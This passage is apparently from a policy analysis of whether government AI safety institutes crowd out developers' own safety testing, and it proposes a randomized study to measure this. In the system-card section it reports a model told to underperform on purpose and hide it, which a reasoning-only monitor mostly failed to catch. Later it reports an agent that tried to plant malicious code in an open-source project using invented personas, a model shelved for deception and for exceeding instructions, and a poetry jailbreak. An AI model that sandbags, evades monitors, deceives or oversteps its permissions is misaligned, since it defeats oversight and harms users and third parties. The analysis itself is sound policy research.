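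The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of a year's turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at the pace of its third-quarter revenue in 2026. California's maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter. CAISI's agreements are voluntary and AISI is not a regulator, so a poor result from either one hurts a developer mainly if it alarms the developer, its customers or a legislator.

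Customers can't yet compare developers the way buyers of chicken could. SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their own risk assessments, but each company describes its own methods. A customer who reads two summaries may learn that both companies tested for biological risk without learning whose model is safer. Some results also have to stay secret, because a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to do the same. FSIS didn't have this problem, since nobody can misuse a count of contaminated carcasses. A government institute could still publish a grade without the details, as FSIS did with its three categories, and say which developers had fixed the flaws it found.

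Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 protects a developer from lawsuits if its model passes a government test. A developer could still cite the test in court as evidence that it had taken care, which might reduce what it expects to pay. This protection would be much weaker than immunity, and weaker still if the institute clearly stated which dangers it had not tested for.

The state has not promised to pay for AI disasters either, but the public would bear much of the cost of any disaster too large for the developer and its insurers to cover. AI developers resemble flood victims who expect aid in this respect, except that most of the damage would fall on other people. More government testing doesn't change that, and it could make matters slightly worse if it reassured developers.

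Trout proposes to deal with this by requiring major developers to insure against catastrophes. Insurance normally makes people less careful because someone else pays for the damage, so the idea works only if insurers counter this by setting premiums according to risk, inspecting their customers and refusing to cover the reckless. Insurers in other industries have a mixed record. Some have audited companies and paid for safety research, while others have charged too little in order to win business or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the idea, would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers it covers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, which would give it a reason to ask how well they test their models.

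## How AI developers have responded so far

With most major models, AI developers publish a system card, a report on what the model can do, how they tested it and what safeguards they added. These cards are the best public record of developers' own safety work. Crowding out could show up in them, or in other company documents, in several ways:

- A developer runs fewer of its own tests in fields that a government institute covers.
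- Its safety staff, or the computing power it uses for safety, shrinks while public work grows.
- It cites a government test in a system card where it used to report one of its own.

There is no clear case so far of a developer doing any of these in response to public work, but the published records are so sparse that such a case would probably not appear in them.

### Tests in the system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good place to look, because it is recent and detailed and Britain's AISI also tested the model. The table counts OpenAI's own tests in four fields:

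| Field | OpenAI's own tests | Outside testers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | 8 | SecureBio, a non-profit |
| Cyberattacks | 6, plus supervised attempts on real software | Irregular, a security company |
| Speeding up AI research | 5 | None listed |
| Evading monitors | At least 5 | AISI |

The last row is the most relevant. Developers use monitoring software to read a model's written reasoning and watch its actions, so they want to know whether a model could hide what it is doing. AISI ran four short tests of this. In one, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any reasoning, and AISI estimated its limit at problems of about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for an earlier model. OpenAI ran similar tests of its own. In one, it told the model to do badly on purpose and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than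 11% of the cases on one set of questions.

OpenAI therefore did not leave this field to the state. It could hardly have done so, since AISI had little time and could not finish testing the model as an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. A developer has more reason to cut its own tests if an institute has months with a model and covers everything the developer would have checked.

OpenAI also retired two biology tests and three cyber tests, but the reasons it gives are unrelated to government work. Two of the cyber tests had become too easy to distinguish between strong models. In one biology test, some versions of the model had worked out part of the answer from the name of a variable in the test's software. OpenAI replaced the biology tests with three new ones based on unpublished laboratory data, and added at least three cyber tests. A company's explanation of its own cuts deserves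 some suspicion, but a developer that was leaving the work to government would have little reason to build replacements.

The record over a longer period looks similar. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Three of them were already in its December 2024 system card for o1, a model that the British and American institutes both tested before release. OpenAI has kept all three through nearly two years of government testing, although it is now considering retiring one because models may have become too capable for it.

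In its 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports five cyber tests of its own, two of them new, alongside AISI's tests on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. On one of AISI's ranges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

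Cyber ranges are probably the best candidate for crowding out in these cards. None of the five tests in Anthropic's summary is a range. Anthropic might have built one if AISI had not offered its own. That would be crowding out, but counting tests from one card to the next wouldn't reveal it, because the test was never built. However, one of Anthropic's two new tests, CyScenarioBench, also measures attacks that take many steps, so Anthropic was adding work close to AISI's in the same card that reported AISI's results.

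The lack of a clear case is weak evidence, mainly because the cards list tests but not how much work went into them. Ten people could have done the work in the table above, or two people with a lot of automated help. Developers also decide what to publish, so if a future card lists fewer tests, the developer may have done less testing or just reported less of it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It finds that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, and that the company stopped disclosing some details about test questions that had leaked into its training data.

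Changes in the models also complicate comparisons between system cards. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the level of cyber ability that OpenAI calls "Critical", for which the company's rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI would probably have expanded its cyber testing for such a model anyway, so government work could have crowded out some of that testing even if the total increased from one card to the next.

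### Promises in safety frameworks

Developers also publish safety frameworks, their rules for when a model needs more testing or stronger safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reviews complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, a campaigner on AI policy. Calvin objects that Anthropic's latest framework drops its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't show that the risks are under control. He also objects that a second, weaker document, the "frontier compliance framework", has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei replied that the company needed both changes for flexibility.

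Anthropic wrote the second document to comply with SB 53. This is the closest thing in the public record to a mandate crowding out a private commitment. California can fine a developer that breaks its published framework, so the developer has a reason to put its more ambitious promises in a separate document the state doesn't enforce. But Anthropic kept its voluntary framework alongside the legal one, and neither document sets a budget. The law may have made the company more careful about its promises without changing its practices.

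Competition is a simpler explanation for Anthropic's dropped promise to slow down. A developer that stops alone loses customers to those that continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Public safety work didn't replace this promise, since no government has offered a substitute for Anthropic slowing down.

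### Staff and computing power

No leading developer publishes a regular count of its safety staff. The best-known cut is OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment team in May 2024. OpenAI had created the team less than a year earlier to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The timing fits crowding out, because Britain's AI Safety Institute had opened in November 2023 and was growing quickly. But Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he left that safety had become a lower priority than products and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI also moved some of the team to other groups, so its total safety effort may have fallen by less than the closure suggests.

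Figures for computing power are just as scarce. Anthropic's 6% comes from a single week. OpenAI says one part of its automated search for ways around GPT-6 Astra's safeguards used about 200,000 hours on A100 chips or their equivalent. That is about 270 chips running for a month, and would cost about $300,000 at an assumed $1.50 an hour. The figure excludes the models that carried out the attacks, which may have used more computing power than the model they were attacking. OpenAI also says its attacking models now get more out of each hour of computing, so a lower figure next time would not necessarily mean less testing.

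The monitoring that OpenAI added for customers may be a larger and more lasting expense. Software now checks GPT-6 Astra for signs of misbehaviour whenever it uses tools, with a few exceptions. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the computing cost as "significant". This cost rises with every customer. The monitoring also has a high private return for OpenAI, because customers will complain if the model deletes their files, so in theory government safety work should crowd out little of it.

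People have moved in both directions between developers and government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute does not say how many of its staff came from developers, but its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, though to promote beneficial uses of AI rather than to work on safety research.

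A few known cases of staff moving to government institutes can't show whether the institutes are shrinking developers' safety teams. Even a full count of moves would leave out whether the developers replaced the people who left. Suppose AISI hired 20 people from developers' safety teams and the developers replaced 15 of them with newcomers to the field. Developers would have 5 fewer safety staff for 20 public hires, a crowd-out rate of 25% by headcount. The loss of experience would be greater, at least until the newcomers had learned the job.

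### Money and credits for public programmes

Developers have also given money to public programmes. The clearest example is AISI's Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with about £15 million. According to the government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project had more than £27 million by February 2026 and had awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed, but the press release does not give their amounts.

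OpenAI's contribution is an encouraging sign of crowding in, because basic alignment research brings a developer little private return. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that it "complements our internal alignment work". But the sum is small for the company. At the £400,000 per researcher used in an earlier example, OpenAI could recover the money by leaving 14 posts empty for a year, and nobody outside would notice. The contribution may also replace gifts that OpenAI would have made directly. In 2023, before AISI had its own fund, the company and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, announced $10 million in grants for outside alignment researchers.

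The offers to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab have a much larger stated value. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million of public money, £100 million from OpenAI in computing and model credits, and up to £100 million from Anthropic in credits, access to models and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies are giving no cash and that the announcement set no period for the public money.

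The cost of the credits to the companies depends on their computing costs and spare capacity. If a developer spends 40p on computing for every £1 it charges, and the laboratory uses half of its credits, credits with a face value of £200 million would cost the two companies £40 million. If the developers had idle chips, the cost would be little more than the electricity. If they were short of chips and turned away paying customers to serve the laboratory, it could approach £100 million, the face value of the credits used. Idle chips seem unlikely, since Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing and Mowshowitz expects it to need more.

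The crowd-out rate depends heavily on these assumptions. If the £200 million of private support is counted at face value against £100 million of public money, the rate is −200%. If the support is counted at a cost of £40 million, the rate is −40%. The rate is zero if the companies would have given the same help anyway. That may be partly true, since OpenAI is providing access through its own Rosalind Biodefense programme. The rate is also zero if only safety effort on AI models counts, because the laboratory's first tasks are to spot outbreaks early and speed up vaccines. The companies may also gain paying customers if scientists who build tools on their models keep using them after the credits run out.

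The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports a gift more directly related to AI safety. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, promised computing worth $50 million a year for five years to British academic groups that study the safety of AI agents. It made the promise about ten days before the government announced AISI's extra money, so it wasn't responding to that funding unless it knew about it in advance.

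### Access for outside testers

Crowding in is easiest to see when a government tester finds a fault and the developer repairs it. In July 2025, the American institute, CAISI, got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI's testers found previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), an unofficial summary of an OpenAI announcement. OpenAI and outside testers worked together to find and fix flaws as they came up. This is the complementary work described in the theory section, in which testing leads to repairs. Nobody has published what the repairs cost or how many of its own tests OpenAI could skip because of the outside testing.

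Anthropic's experience with AISI shows that an alarming test result can have more than one effect. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes AISI's cyber tests of several models, in which testers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access, took 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real harm.

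Anthropic responded by tightening its containment and monitoring, and began to review its cyber tests involving real systems. In Anthropic's own simulation, the next version, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. This looks like crowding in, with a government test leading the company to make repairs and run more tests of its own. But other security incidents were pushing Anthropic the same way, so AISI wasn't the only cause.

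Anthropic also paused some outside cyber tests, and it did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. Neither side has explained why. Only selected American organisations can use the model, but the same was true of Mythos 5, which AISI did test. If the bad result contributed to that decision, a public test crowded in private work but also lost AISI the chance to test the next model. Crowding out normally means public work reduces private work, but as long as access is voluntary, a developer can also reduce public work by refusing access.

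The episode is a rare chance to see what a developer does when public testing disappears. If Anthropic had been relying on AISI, it would be expected to expand its own tests to fill the gap. Anthropic's system card for this release describes the company's own pre-deployment tests, as earlier cards did, but it gives no staff hours that could show an expansion. Even those figures could not show whether the loss of public testing changed how much Anthropic tested, because Anthropic made the decision itself, probably for reasons that also affected its testing.

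Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, it will do this on its own, but wants its other proposals for slowing AI development to apply to the whole industry. Evaluators who work inside a company can examine models before release and watch how its staff use them. Hosting them would take staff time, secure equipment and computing power, so it would add to private safety effort unless the evaluators replaced Anthropic's own checkers. The plan may also be a response to the prospect of a law. Amodei has proposed requiring all frontier developers to admit such evaluators, and a company that already hosts them would find the law easier to obey than its rivals would.

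### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes these findings to OpenAI's internal tests.

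The decision shows that after almost three years of government testing, OpenAI's own tests could still stop a product. A company that had left testing to the government would not have found the problem itself, or would have waited for an institute to raise it.

The OpenAI example does not show how much testing the company would have done without AISI and CAISI. It is also weak evidence about safety work that mainly benefits the public. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for these faults and act on them. If a developer held back a model popular with customers because it might help a stranger make a pathogen, that would be stronger evidence.

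The cancellation may also have done OpenAI little commercial harm. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and two smaller models the week before, so customers already had something new. The timing might have mattered too, since OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, the day before developers signed the White House accord, when a display of caution would have been particularly useful. The decision could still have been sincere, but one apparent sacrifice by one company isn't enough evidence to distinguish sincere caution from self-interest.

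### Three changes in public policy

A better way to detect crowding out would be to study how developers responded to sudden changes in public safety work. Three recent changes could serve as natural experiments, meaning events that researchers didn't control but that resemble an experiment in their effects.

On 20 January 2025, the new Trump administration suggested that federal agencies consider firing their probationary employees, a group that includes most people hired recently. Almost everyone at the US AI Safety Institute was on probation, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025). By March the firings had not happened, and the administration had clarified that it was not ordering them. In June it renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a narrower focus on security.

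If American developers had been relying on the institute, they should have planned more tests of their own while its survival was in doubt. There are no public figures on whether they did. The change was also mild, because the institute survived and was testing ChatGPT Agent by July, and AISI in Britain kept working with the same companies throughout. On that same day in January, President Trump also revoked an order that had required developers to report safety tests to the government, which reduced state pressure on them, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model that made American developers worry about losing their lead. Either event might have led developers to cut safety work, and a cut would have hidden any increase caused by the institute's troubles.

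One government mandate changed on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models took effect. OpenAI's safety effort visibly grew soon afterwards. With GPT-6 Astra in September, it began monitoring customers' use, encrypted the files that contain the model, and required each such model to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use it widely. But OpenAI attributes these steps to the model's cyber abilities and to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and does not mention European fines.

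It is also hard to compare developers' behavior before and after enforcement began in August 2026, because they had been under the same legal duties since August 2025 and knew when enforcement would begin. A developer that prepared early would show no change in August 2026. There is no good comparison group either, since the leading Western developers all sell in Europe. Other governments were also acting at about the same time. Earlier in 2026, a US export-control order had led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user worldwide, as Simula notes. An event like that could easily affect a company's safety plans more than the possibility of a fine.

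The newest change is the increase in AISI's budget, which the British government announced in late October 2026. It is too early to see how developers will respond, because AISI first has to hire people, and the next few system cards will mostly describe tests that developers planned before the announcement. It would make sense to first check for a response in the second half of 2027.

By then there will be many other possible explanations for whatever developers do. Anthropic filed for its share sale two days after the government published the details of its package, and new shareholders may want the company to spend less on work that earns nothing. Slower growth in the third quarter could add to that pressure. But a cash shortage would not convincingly explain a cut, because the company has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz.

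The rest of the British package makes the effect of AISI's funding even harder to isolate. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists £130 million for defending infrastructure and businesses against cyberattacks, and the biosecurity laboratory will also be recruiting. These efforts and AISI will need some of the same specialists, so if developers lose security staff in 2027, AISI may have hired only a few of them.

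A cut in one kind of safety work could also be hard to notice because developers have so much other safety work to do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that outside researchers regularly find dangerous gaps in developers' safeguards. In one case, academics in Italy used poetry to get instructions related to bombs from a model. If AISI took over some of a team's testing, the team could move straight on to problems like this one.

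### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers would first need better records. For each new model, a developer would log the staff hours and computing power it spent on each field of safety work, such as biology, cyberattacks and evading monitors. It would use the same definitions every time and include outside contractors. The institute would log its own work in the same way. Developers would not want rivals to see these records, but an auditor or a national statistics office could hold them and publish only the results. The records should also show where individual safety staff go when they change employers and whether the old employer fills the post.

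The institute could then create a comparison deliberately. AISI has too few people to test every model in depth in every field, so it has to choose anyway. It could give each new model a basic test in all fields and draw lots to decide which fields get extra attention. It would tell the developer which fields were drawn before the developer planned its own tests. The lottery should leave out any field in which an institute already suspects a serious danger.

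Comparing fields within the same model avoids most of the problems with the natural experiments. A fall in revenue or a new rival would affect both the developer's biology testing and its cyber testing, so it should not make one grow faster than the other. The lottery also prevents the institute from choosing fields in which developers were about to increase or reduce their own testing.

Suppose a developer spent 2,000 hours on biology and 2,000 on cyberattacks for its last model. For the next one, the institute draws biology and adds 1,000 hours, while the developer spends 2,100 hours on biology and 2,400 on cyberattacks. If the developer would also have spent 2,400 hours on biology without the institute, it spent 300 fewer than it otherwise would have. The crowd-out rate is then 30% of the institute's 1,000 hours.

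But the developer may have moved people from biology to cyberattacks. If it would have spent 2,250 hours on each without the institute, then it moved 150 hours and its total safety effort stayed at 4,500 hours. The comparison between fields would give a crowd-out rate of 30%, although the true rate for total safety effort was zero. To detect this, the institute would also have to randomly choose which models get extra attention in several fields and which get only the basic test. Researchers could then compare developers' total safety effort on the two groups.

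A developer that learns in advance about extra government testing may cut its own tests, while a developer that receives a worrying result may do more work to fix the problem. The institute could separate these effects by telling some developers about the extra testing beforehand and others only afterwards. The difference in how much testing the two groups did before the results arrived would show how much those told in advance had relied on the state. Work that began after the results arrived would mostly be to fix the problems found.

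The main limitation is the small number of developers. If four developers each release three major models a year and the study covers four fields, it would have 48 observations a year, half of them with extra government testing. Suppose also that a developer's hours in a field typically vary by 40% for unrelated reasons, and that the institute's extra work is half as large as the developer's own. By the usual statistical standards, a one-year study would probably detect crowding out only if the rate was about 65% or higher. After three years, the threshold would fall to about 37%. Both figures would be lower if a developer's hours in different fields tend to rise and fall together, because comparing fields within a model cancels out whatever affects them all. Comparing total effort between models would take even longer, because it yields only 12 observations a year.

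A study of this size could therefore distinguish nearly complete crowding out from none within about a year, but it could not distinguish 10% crowding out from 30%. It would also depend on developers agreeing to take part and giving the institute access to every model the lottery selected. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 shows how easily that could fail. If developers could withdraw after seeing the draw, the study would be left with the models they were most willing to let the government test.
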